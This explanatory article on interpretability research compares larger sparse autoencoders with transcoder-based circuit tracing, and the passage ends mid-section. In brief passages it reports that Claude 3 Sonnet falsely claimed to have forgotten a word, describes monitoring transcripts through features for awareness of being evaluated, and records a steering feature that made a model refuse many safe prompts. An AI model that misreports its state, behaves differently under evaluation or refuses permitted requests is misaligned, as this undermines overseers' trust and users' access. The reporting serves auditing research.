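# Explaining Language Model Behaviour from Internal Features: Modelling Computation Compared with Larger Sparse Autoencoders

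## What it means to explain an output from internal features

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Its developers can inspect every number and arithmetic step inside the network and still be unable to explain in ordinary terms why it gave one continuation a higher probability than another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find such explanations. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to reverse engineering a compiled program into source code that a person can read.

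Much of this work relies on features, which are units that researchers extract from the network's internal activity by training a second model on it. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept or function, but they disagree about how much of an output such features explain and about which second model to train, if any.

### From text to next-token scores

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model looks up each token's embedding, a vector of hundreds of numbers in a small model and sometimes tens of thousands in a large one. The embedding is the starting value of the token's residual stream, which Elhage and colleagues describe as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream itself does no processing. Each layer uses one matrix to take its input from the stream (reading) and another to add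 its result back (writing).

Almost all current language models are transformers, which stack many blocks of two layers each. The first layer in each block is an attention layer, which consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head copies information from one token's residual stream into another's. The head calculates which token to copy from separately from what to copy, so a method can explain what information a head moved without explaining why it came from that token.

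The other layer in the block is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The numbers in the middle are the neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as there are dimensions in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of most of their analysis because they had had much less success understanding them.

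After the last block, a final matrix turns the residual stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, from which the model samples the next token (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). Explaining an output usually means explaining why one logit was higher than the rest. The explanation is sometimes simple, as when the embedding of "Barack" raises the logit of "Obama" by passing straight down the residual stream, but most outputs worth explaining depend on what the layers add.

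### Why single neurons mix meanings

Few neurons in language models seem to respond to only one thing, so an observer usually can't tell what a model is computing by listing its active neurons. One neuron in a small language model, for example, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The coordinates of the residual stream are even less suitable as units of explanation, because they have no special standing. If one rotated the whole space, and rotated the matrices that read from and write to it to match, the model would behave exactly the same.

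*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) developed the leading account of the mixing, called superposition. It starts from the idea that a network represents each feature as a direction in its space of activations, so that an activation vector is a sum of directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but for far more that are almost at right angles, and a network that uses these can represent more features than it has dimensions. This causes interference, because one active feature also registers faintly as several others. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, those that interfere are rarely active together, and a nonlinear function can filter out the faint traces.

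In their smallest demonstration, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. As the researchers made the features sparser, the network began to store more of them, no longer all at right angles. A version without the nonlinear step did not do this at any level of sparsity. The experiment shows that superposition can arise from ordinary training, in a case where the true features are known. The researchers say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Superposition is a well-motivated explanation for polysemantic neurons in large models, but it remains a hypothesis.

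### The sparse autoencoder

If features are directions and only a few are active at a time, it should be possible to recover them from a large sample of activations. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard tool for the attempt. In the notation of McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a Google release of interpretability models for the Gemma 3 family, it has an encoder and a decoder:

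f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is an activation vector with n numbers, taken from one place in the model. The encoder matrix W_enc turns it into M numbers, where M, the dictionary size, is usually much larger than n. The function σ sets most of these to zero. The result, f(x), gives the strength of each active feature. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active features in proportion to their strengths. The two b terms are constant offsets. In Gemma Scope 2, the dictionaries for the residual stream range from about 16,000 features to about a million.

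Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make this loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second counts the nonzero features, and λ sets how much the error may rise for each feature removed. Earlier SAEs penalised the sum of the feature strengths instead, which also produces sparsity but pushes the strengths towards zero.

Three choices of σ are common in the literature. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others unchanged. TopK keeps the K largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU sets numbers below a threshold to zero and leaves larger numbers unchanged. Each feature has its own threshold, which is learned during training.

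The training loss does not refer to meaning, and training uses no labels. A person or another language model names the features afterwards by looking at the texts that activate them. For this reason, McDougall and colleagues call the learned units "latents" and reserve "feature" for the concepts that the language model supposedly represents. Many other researchers use "feature" for both.

Suppose the activation is x = (3, 1) and the SAE has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same three directions, and all offsets are zero. Multiplying x by the encoder directions gives 3, 1 and −2.6. With ReLU the strengths are (3, 1, 0), and the decoder returns 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1), an exact reconstruction from two features. With JumpReLU and a threshold of 1.5, only the first feature remains active, so the reconstruction is (3, 0) and its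 squared error is 1. The loss is 2λ with two features and 1 + λ with one, so training will drop the second feature once λ exceeds 1.

The same toy dictionary also shows interference. An activation of (−3, −4) switches on only the third feature, at strength 5, and the decoder reconstructs the activation exactly. But if the first feature were present at strength 3 and the third at strength 5, the activation would be (0, −4), and the encoder would give the third feature a strength of 3.2 and the first a strength of 0. Three features fit into two dimensions only if the overlapping ones rarely occur together.

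### How good is a reconstruction?

Researchers describe an SAE with three numbers. L0 is the average number of features active per token; it was 2 or 1 in the example, and Gemma Scope 2 aims at values between 10 and 150. Reconstruction error is the share of the activation's variance that the features do not account for:

reconstruction error = mean of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ mean of ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation. Zero is perfect, and one is no better than always guessing the average. Papers often call this quantity FVU, the fraction of variance unexplained.

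Researchers measure loss increase by replacing x with its reconstruction x̂, running the language model's remaining layers, and measuring how much worse the model predicts real text. They measure prediction with cross-entropy, the average negative log probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Raw differences in cross-entropy are hard for most readers to interpret, so some researchers convert them into training compute. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites one result in which the reconstruction worsened prediction as much as cutting the model's pretraining compute to a tenth.

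A small reconstruction error does not guarantee a small loss increase. In the invented example, the reconstruction (3, 0) misses only a tenth of the squared length of (3, 1). That error is harmless if the next layer uses only the first coordinate, but it removes all the information the layer uses if that layer depends only on the second. The reconstruction (2, 1) has the same squared error but changes only the first coordinate, so it is harmful in the first case and harmless in the second. Deshpande (2026) proves more generally, in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, that two reconstructions can have equal squared error and equal L0 but differ in which quantities a linear readout can recover from them. His proof concerns readouts fitted afresh to each reconstruction. The later layers of a language model are fixed, so if anything, such differences should affect them more.

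The direction of an error therefore matters as well as its length. In earlier experiments on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model, an SAE's reconstruction changed the next-token probabilities far more than a random shift of the same length, which looked like a defect specific to SAEs. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison with shifts whose statistical spread matched that of real activations. This closed most of the gap, though by different amounts in different layers. The result suggests that SAE errors are fairly ordinary and that the purely random shifts had unusually little effect.

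The effect of an SAE's reconstruction error also depends on where in the model it occurs. McDougall and colleagues found roughly the same reconstruction error for SAEs on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs, but the residual stream SAEs consistently increased the loss more. This is presumably because the residual stream carries everything computed so far, while attention and MLP outputs each carry one layer's contribution.

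Reconstruction error also has a cruder problem because it averages over variance. In many models a few coordinates take enormous values at certain tokens, and these "massive activations" put most of the variance along a single direction. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well will score well almost regardless of how it handles the rest. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that if the direction holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it nearly perfectly, the error on everything else is about 1/(1 − w) times the reported figure. The paper's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. This is the extreme case; the factor is about 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, and rescaling the activations greatly weakens the effect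 in some other published dictionaries.

### Three things "explain" can mean

In another invented case, a model continues "She poured the tea into a" with "cup". One kind of explanation lists the features active at the last token, such as one for hot drinks and one for containers. A more demanding kind predicts the output from the features, so that someone who saw only their strengths could work out that "cup" gets the top score. An explanation can also predict the effect of changing a feature, for example that "bucket" should overtake "cup" if the hot drinks feature is switched off.

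Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and concluded that researchers have to test them separately. They consider a feature's label poorly supported if it rests only on selected texts that activate the feature. A better test is whether the label predicts the feature's activity on unseen texts, including near misses. Even then, some common scores are about as high for networks with randomised weights as for trained ones. A good label shows that a feature tracks something in the text, but not that the network uses the feature.

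Predicting the output has a similar weakness. A feature for "teatime scenes" might predict "cup" very well even if no later layer uses it.

Changing a feature gets closer to cause and effect, provided that the experimenter changes only the feature. Simply feeding the model an edited reconstruction also throws away whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, and the output may shift for that reason alone. The usual remedy is to leave the original activation in place and add only the difference:

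x′ = x + W_dec (f′ − f)

where f′ is the edited list of strengths.

A result of this kind may reflect the SAE rather than the language model. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much damage their removal from the reconstruction caused. In the five models where the ranking was least stable, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no counterpart in a second SAE trained from a different random start, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Each SAE appears to have rebuilt the dominant direction from several features whose other components cancelled, so removing one feature left the others' components uncancelled. The damage was real, but it came from how that particular SAE had split the direction among its features. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the SAEs, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 recurred in the affected models.

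A further difficulty is that changing several features at once may not produce the sum of their individual effects. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at one site in Gemma 3 1B and found almost no correlation (−0.11 to 0.03) between reconstruction error and two measures of failure to capture the joint effects of features. This evidence is narrow, but it doesn't support judging this kind of explanation by reconstruction alone.

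An edit to a model's internal features can change the output as predicted and still mislead about how the model normally produces that output. Lamsiyah and colleagues recount an experiment in which an edit along one direction changed a model's answer as intended. The direction turned out to combine a part that correlated with the concept but had no connection to the output, and a part that affected the output but was normally inactive. The edit had therefore worked through a mechanism that the model did not otherwise use. Conversely, removing something the model uses leaves the output unchanged if the model also computes the same thing elsewhere.

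### The dispute

Even if all of this went well at one layer, an observer who learned that the containers feature was active halfway through the model would still not know which earlier features produced it or what later layers did with it. An SAE only reconstructs the activation vector it is given, and its standard loss doesn't involve the layers before or after. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits the task into two steps, first identifying the features and then describing the circuits through which they interact to produce an output.

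Some researchers focus on larger sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because wider SAEs capture some features that narrower ones miss entirely. In their view, nobody can reliably trace links between features until the set of features is good. Others prefer to model the computation. They use transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input, and build a replacement model by substituting them for the MLP layers. This makes the links between features much easier to calculate, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the replacement model may reach the same output as the original by different mechanisms.

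Others doubt that either kind of extra model is needed. Some would trace circuits through the network's own neurons and weights, whether or not the neurons are polysemantic, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that MLP neurons can replace transcoder features in their method and still produce useful insights. Others would choose a method according to the purpose of the explanation. To detect a known property, Lamsiyah and colleagues advise starting with a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations with labelled examples. To control an output, they advise trying a direction taken straight from the activations before turning to a dictionary. They find SAEs more compelling where a reusable vocabulary of features helps researchers discover things they did not know to look for.

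## The case for larger sparse autoencoders

Researchers who favour larger SAEs point to how much language models know. Models can write about individual streets, rare diseases and obscure films. If each of these has its own direction in the activations, a dictionary of a few thousand features can represent only the common ones, and the rest end up in the reconstruction error. Tracing also becomes less accurate, because when the model uses a concept that has no feature, researchers have to attribute its effect to a related feature or leave it as error.

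Reconstruction improves smoothly as dictionaries grow, so a laboratory can estimate how much a larger dictionary will help before training it. Each dictionary also needs to be trained only once. After that, finding the feature for a new concept often takes only a prompt or two, whereas a probe needs new labelled examples for each concept.

### Thirty-four million features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Until 2024 it was unclear whether SAEs would work on large models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

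Templeton and colleagues count a feature as dead if it never activates in a sample of 10 million tokens. Roughly 2%, 35% and 65% of the features in their three dictionaries, from smallest to largest, were dead. That leaves about 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live features. The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live features.

Some of the live features were surprisingly abstract. One in the smallest dictionary was active on a misspelt variable name in Python, similar mistakes in C and Scheme, division by zero and invalid function inputs, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When Templeton and colleagues forced it to a high value on correct code, the model produced an error message. Forcing it to a strongly negative value on faulty code made the model print the result the code would have given without the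 bug.

Templeton and colleagues tested whether SAEs trained on the residual stream only rediscover neurons in the earlier MLP layers, which write to that stream. They compared a random sample of features from the smallest SAE with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. Randomly chosen features also scored higher than randomly chosen neurons on an automated interpretability test, in which Claude 3 Opus described each feature or neuron and then predicted its activity on unseen text.

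### How common a concept has to be

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the 34-million-feature dictionary. To find out what determines whether a concept gets a feature, they took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They gave the model a prompt that named the concept and picked the five features most active on its last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then wrote a description of each feature, and a person judged whether any description referred specifically to the concept.

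Frequency in the training text turned out to matter a great deal. Common elements almost always had a feature and rarely mentioned ones did not. The cut-off was similar across the four categories and moved with the size of the dictionary:

frequency at which a concept has a 50% chance of a feature ≈ 1 ÷ number of live features

The measured cut-offs were consistently slightly lower than the rule predicts, so the dictionaries did a little better than expected. For the largest dictionary, the rule gives a cut-off of about one mention in 12 million tokens. A concept that comes up once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled frequency by the number of live features, the curves for all three dictionaries nearly coincided.

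They speculate that this may be explained by Zipf's law, which says that the nth most common item in a collection is about 1/n as frequent as the most common one. If a dictionary holds the N most common concepts, the rarest of them should have a frequency proportional to 1/N.

This is the best piece of evidence for larger dictionaries, because it turns the claim that small dictionaries miss things into a rule that other researchers can test. But the concepts were all single words, and their frequencies came from a plain text search that counts, for example, the verb "lead" as the metal. A feature that ranked sixth on the last token would also have counted as missing.

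A more serious problem is that a missing feature doesn't prove that the information is missing. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. Some of the boroughs without their own feature may be represented in this way. The reconstruction could then be fine, but a reader of the feature list would have to work out the combination, which makes the explanation harder to use.

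It is also unclear whether a concept's frequency in the model's training text or in the SAE's matters. The experiment can't separate the two because the SAEs were trained on text very similar to Claude 3 Sonnet's training text. If the SAE's text matters, a researcher interested in one subject could train a modest dictionary on more text about it, which would weaken the case for larger SAEs, at least for people who know in advance what they are looking for. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that specialised sampling does improve access to rare concepts.

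### How reconstruction improves with size

Templeton and colleagues found that training loss fell roughly as a power law in compute when they split the compute well between more features and longer training. This means that each doubling of compute reduced the loss by about the same proportion. But their loss combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty, and they had little confidence that it was the best measure of a dictionary's quality.

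In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 16 million features on GPT-4, then OpenAI's flagship model. They used TopK, which fixes the number of active features. They also largely solved the problem of dead features, which stop activating during training. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of features died. The researchers initialised each encoder as the transpose of its decoder and added a training term that makes dead features reconstruct what the live ones miss. With both changes, only 7% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead.

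They considered it somewhat unprincipled to rank dictionaries by the error reached for a given amount of computing. The features are what researchers want from an SAE, and a wider dictionary has an easier time reconstructing anything. They therefore also trained dictionaries until the error stopped falling, and fitted this law to the results:

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k log k + β_n log n + γ log k log n) + exp(ζ + η log k)

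Here L is the reconstruction error, n is the dictionary size and k is the number of active features per token. The fitted constants for GPT-4 are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. The law is easier to read without the logarithms:

L(n, k) = e^α · k^β_k · n^(β_n + γ log k) + e^ζ · k^η

- The constant e^α sets the overall scale of the error that a larger dictionary can remove.
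- The exponent on n gives the speed of improvement. It is −0.16 when k is 32, so doubling the dictionary removes about 11% of the removable error. When k is 128 it is −0.22, and doubling removes about 14%. The constant γ produces this difference: size helps more when more features may be active at once.
- The constant β_k is positive, as if extra active features made matters worse. But γ also multiplies log k by log n, and for any dictionary of more than about 500 features this outweighs β_k, so extra active features reduce the error.
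- The last part, e^ζ · k^η, doesn't contain n at all. It is a floor that no dictionary size can get below, and it sinks slowly as k rises.

Putting sizes into the formula gives a sense of what a larger dictionary gains:

| Active features per token | Error with 1 million features | Error with 16 million features | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

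The improvement is predictable, as the argument requires, but slow. With 32 active features, making the dictionary 16 times larger lowers the error by about a sixth. Allowing four times as many active features in the smaller dictionary lowers the error more, but gives someone a longer list of features to read on every token. If the fitted error floor is right, even an unlimited dictionary with 32 active features would leave a fifth of the variance unexplained.

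What that fifth consists of matters a lot for this programme. Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor, but including one made their fits substantially better. They suggest that the activations may contain unstructured noise, or structure other than a sparse sum of directions. Noise would be harmless, but other structure could be something the model uses and that no SAE of this type will ever capture. It isn't clear from their data which explanation is right.

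With k held fixed, larger models in the GPT-4 family also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly than it did for smaller models as the dictionaries grew.

The basic pattern also appears outside GPT-4. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) studied text embeddings, vectors that each summarise a whole text, and found that error fell as a power law in dictionary size. The exponents ranged from 0.12 to 0.18 in magnitude and rose with the number of active features, k. The GPT-4 law gives similar values for small k, although its exponents describe only the error above the floor.

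An unlimited dictionary could assign a separate feature to every activation and reconstruct everything without revealing any structure, so low reconstruction error can't be the final goal. Gao and colleagues therefore used other measures of quality. They tested how well the best single feature solved each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, on properties such as sentiment. They also removed features one at a time and measured how many next-token scores changed. In GPT-2 small, both measures generally improved with dictionary size. Removing one feature affected the equivalent of 10–14% of the vocabulary, compared with 60% for removing one coordinate of the residual stream.

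These results are encouraging, but they come from a small model. In GPT-4, a large share of the texts that activated a feature didn't fit a single meaning. Gao and colleagues thought better techniques and greater scale might fix this.

### More dictionaries, and their use in audits

Open releases since then, including Gemma Scope 2, have grown more by covering additional layers and models than by making each dictionary wider. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SAEs for three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, but each dictionary has only about 16,000 or 65,000 features. The millions in the title are a total across many dictionaries. The smallest model has 28 layers with three sites per layer, so its 65,000-feature dictionaries add up to about 5.5 million features. Many of these presumably represent the same concept at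 different layers.

One comparison by He and colleagues goes against the idea that larger is better. On attention outputs, with the same number of active features, the 65,000-feature dictionaries preserved the model's predictions less reliably than the 16,000-feature ones. At one early layer, the larger dictionary also had an unusually high reconstruction error. The researchers suggest that the extra capacity led the SAE to break stable features into less consistent pieces. This result doesn't contradict the scaling laws of Gao and colleagues, who fitted theirs to the residual stream, but it is a reason not to assume that those laws hold everywhere.

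He and colleagues also used one feature to make the models refuse requests. They found it by giving the model a harmful request with a refusal and looking for features that were often and strongly active on the refusal. Adding the feature's direction to the residual stream raised Qwen3-4B's refusal rate on one test set from 68.5% to 95% for unsafe prompts and from 3.2% to 51.6% for safe ones. The stated aim was to make the model refuse everything, so both increases count as successes, but the feature is a crude control. The scoring was also crude, because it counted any reply with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal.

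Auditors can use a large dictionary to look for unexpected features. In one test, Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word. The model claimed to have forgotten it, although a transformer can't do this. One of the features active just before the reply was for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When the researchers forced this feature to twice its maximum value, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. The researchers say they might not have predicted that this feature would be active.

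By 2026 Anthropic was using SAEs to study worrying behaviour in its own models. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes how researchers collect transcripts that show such behaviour, look for important features in them, such as those for distress or awareness of being under evaluation, and then use those features to monitor other transcripts or trace how the behaviour arose. For the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, the safety report that came with the model, Anthropic used contrastive prompts to isolate groups of relevant features.

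The same document describes this as awkward because an SAE lists features separately for each token. A 500-token reply with 100 active features per token produces 50,000 entries, many of which concern syntax or particular words. Der, Kamath and Thompson, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, tried training an SAE on the residual stream averaged over all the tokens in a conversation turn. The same reply then produces about 100 entries.

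They tested this on Qwen-2.5-7B with a puzzle that asks for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The recorded answer was 95, which is wrong. The most active features of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the top feature of the turn-averaged SAE concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. In a larger comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the turn-averaged features to be the more complete description of a turn 77% of the time. They were less reliable for identifying which of ten turns they came from, with 74% correct compared with 95% for ordinary features.

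Anthropic asks readers to treat these results as preliminary, and the judge was a language model. Still, they point to a problem that larger dictionaries don't solve, which is how an auditor can pick out the few features that matter when more are already active than anyone can read.

### From active features to causes

How active a feature is turns out to be a poor guide to its importance for the output. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence ending "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and asked which features raised the score of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany". They estimated each feature's effect as

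effect of feature i ≈ f_i × (g · v_i)

where f_i is the feature's strength, v_i is its direction and g is the gradient, which gives the change in the score difference for a small change in each coordinate of the activation. They then checked the estimates by ablation, setting each feature to zero in turn and running the rest of the model. Across their case studies, the estimates had a correlation of 0.8 with the ablation effects.

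The five features with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activity alone, and the California feature ranked 97th. When the researchers changed the question to one about the team's biggest rival, the Bryant and Lakers features still mattered but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect, as expected if the explanation is right.

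Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the method found only features tied to the input or the output, perhaps because the interesting steps happened before or after the one layer they studied. Even for the Bryant prompt, the method identifies features that contribute to the answer without showing whether the Lakers feature led to the California feature.

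### Sparse feature circuits

To get those links, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, placed SAEs throughout Pythia-70M, a very small open model. In each layer, they trained a separate SAE for each of the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as its activation had dimensions.

The method begins by rewriting each activation as

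x = Σ f_i v_i + b + ε

where b is a constant offset and ε is whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. The two sides are equal by definition, so the model's output stays exactly the same. But the feature strengths are now variables in the model's own computation, and the researchers can change them or take gradients with respect to them. Each ε becomes an error node and competes with the features for a place in the explanation. In these SAEs the errors held between 1% and 15% of the variance.

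Next comes a number m that measures the behaviour in question. For the choice between "is" and "are", the researchers take two prompts, "The teacher" and "The teachers", and define m as the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The indirect effect of a node a is the change in m when the model reads the singular prompt but a takes the value it would have on the plural one:

IE(a) = m(singular prompt, with a set to a_plural) − m(singular prompt)

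An exact calculation needs a separate run of the model for every node. A gradient gives an estimate for all of them at once:

IE(a) ≈ ∇_a m · (a_plural − a_singular)

This treats m as a straight line between the two values of a, so the estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose a goes from 1 to 5, and m is zero until a reaches 2, then rises by 1 for each further unit of a. The true effect is 3, but the gradient at the starting point is zero, so the estimate is zero too. Marks and colleagues found that the simple estimate was accurate for most nodes but too low in the earliest layers, so they averaged the gradients at ten points between the two values. In the example, eight of the ten points lie above 2, so the average gradient is 0.8 and the estimate is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, close to the true effect of 3.

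The researchers keep the nodes whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold, then compute the links between them. For each pair of nodes, they multiply the earlier node's influence on the later one by the later node's influence on m. For links between one layer's residual stream and the next, they subtract the influence that passes through the attention and MLP nodes in between, to avoid counting it twice. The gradients come from particular prompts, so a link describes how two features interact on those prompts and may differ on others.

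They test the finished circuit by ablation, setting every node outside it to its average value:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(M) − m(∅))

C is the circuit, M is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every node set to its average. A score of 1 means the circuit reproduces all the behaviour. The score measures only output, not how closely the circuit follows the model's own steps (mechanistic faithfulness).

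Across four types of sentence, fewer than 100 nodes reproduced most of the behaviour, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 to reproduce half. This comparison favours the features for two reasons. First, an error node is a whole vector and can carry far more information than one neuron can, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge, and removing the residual stream's error nodes severely damaged the circuits. Second, Marks and colleagues count any single coordinate of an activation as a neuron, including coordinates of the residual stream, which nobody expects to be meaningful.

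The circuit the researchers interpreted in detail handles sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with a distant subject. Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural. Others detect the boundary of the relative clause and help carry that information to its end, where further features promote the matching verb form. The researchers used a strict threshold to keep the circuit readable, and the resulting 86-node circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

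Marks and colleagues report a general impression that error nodes accounted for less of the total effect in circuits built on better SAEs, but they give no measurements. If larger dictionaries shrink the errors, more of each circuit will consist of features a person can interpret.

### Removing gender from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also tested whether people could act on the information in a circuit. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses. Gender and profession matched perfectly in this training data, so the labels didn't show which one the classifier should use. They then computed the 67-feature circuit behind the classifier's answers. After looking at the texts that activated each feature and the words it promoted, they judged 55 features irrelevant to profession and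 set them to zero.

The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. A good classifier should predict profession well and agree with gender only half the time. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession (%) | Gender (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
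| The same, then retrained on the original data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The features did nearly as well as balanced training data, though the method never used that data. The researchers couldn't interpret enough neurons to choose them by hand, so they picked them using labels from the balanced set, but the neurons still did much worse. Choosing the 55 features automatically with those labels matched the human choice on profession but did worse on the weakest group, at 62.9%.

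This is good evidence that the descriptions of the features were accurate enough to act on, but it comes from a tiny model and a classifier with two possible answers, where one person could read the whole circuit. Marks and colleagues then generated circuits for thousands of behaviours automatically, by grouping texts on which the model's internal activity was similar. Some groups contained more than one mechanism. For example, the model predicted "to" in one way after verbs that take an infinitive and in another after the object of a verb. Evaluating so many circuits without a practical task like the biographies remains an open problem.

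## The case for modelling the computation with transcoders

The links that Marks and colleagues calculated may hold only on the prompts they chose. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, illustrate the problem with a feature for Polish surnames. Suppose this feature comes before an MLP layer and, on one prompt, helps to activate a feature after the layer. We can't tell from that prompt whether a feature for English surnames would have the same effect, or whether the Polish surname feature is sometimes active when the later feature isn't. Averaging over many prompts hides what happened on each one.

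Dunefsky and colleagues responded by training a sparse imitation of the MLP layer, called a transcoder. Part of each link between transcoder features is the same for every prompt, and researchers can calculate that part from the weights alone.

### Why links through an MLP change with the prompt

Features before and after an MLP layer are connected through its neurons. Suppose that a neuron's input is the strength of one feature, a, plus a contribution c from everything else in the prompt:

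neuron output = ReLU(a + c)

If the feature has a strength of 2, its effect on the neuron depends on c:

| Contribution of everything else (c) | Output with the feature | Output without it | Effect of the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron passes on the feature's full effect in one context and blocks it completely in another. The average effect is 1, which is wrong in two of the three contexts.

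A real feature acts through many neurons at once. For small changes, the strength of the link from feature i before the layer to an active feature j after it is

link = Σ_n (d_i · r_n) s_n (w_n · e_j)

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, r_n is the direction that neuron n reads, w_n is the direction it writes, and e_j is the encoder direction of feature j. These are all fixed after training, but s_n is the slope of the neuron's nonlinear function at its current input. For a ReLU, this slope is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer, so a single link can depend on 3,072 slopes, each of which depends on the whole input to the layer. Dropping most of the terms rarely helps, because SAE features tend to combine very many neurons.

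### A sparse imitation of the layer

A transcoder has the same form as an SAE. If x is the input to an MLP layer, then

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Dunefsky and colleagues trained it to make this loss small:

L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

The last term is the same penalty as in earlier SAEs. The only change is the target, which is the layer's output instead of the transcoder's input. Other researchers had already proposed the idea under names such as "MLP stretchers", but had not explored it in detail.

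Each transcoder feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the residual stream. In an SAE both directions describe the same activation vector, but in a transcoder they can represent quite different things, so a feature works like a rule for what to add to the output when the input contains something specific. The transcoder is itself an MLP, with more hidden units than the original but far fewer of them active. For GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues used 24,576 features per layer, eight times the number of neurons.

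### Why the links become simple

Each transcoder feature has its own ReLU, and the direct path from one feature to another along the residual stream contains no other neurons. If a feature j in a later layer is active, its strength is

a_j = e_j · x + b_j

The residual stream x is a sum that includes every earlier layer's output. If an earlier layer has an accurate transcoder, that layer's output is roughly the sum of its feature directions d_i, each multiplied by its strength a_i, plus a constant. The dot product of e_j with this sum is the sum of the separate dot products, so each earlier feature makes its own contribution:

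contribution of feature i to feature j = a_i (d_i · e_j)

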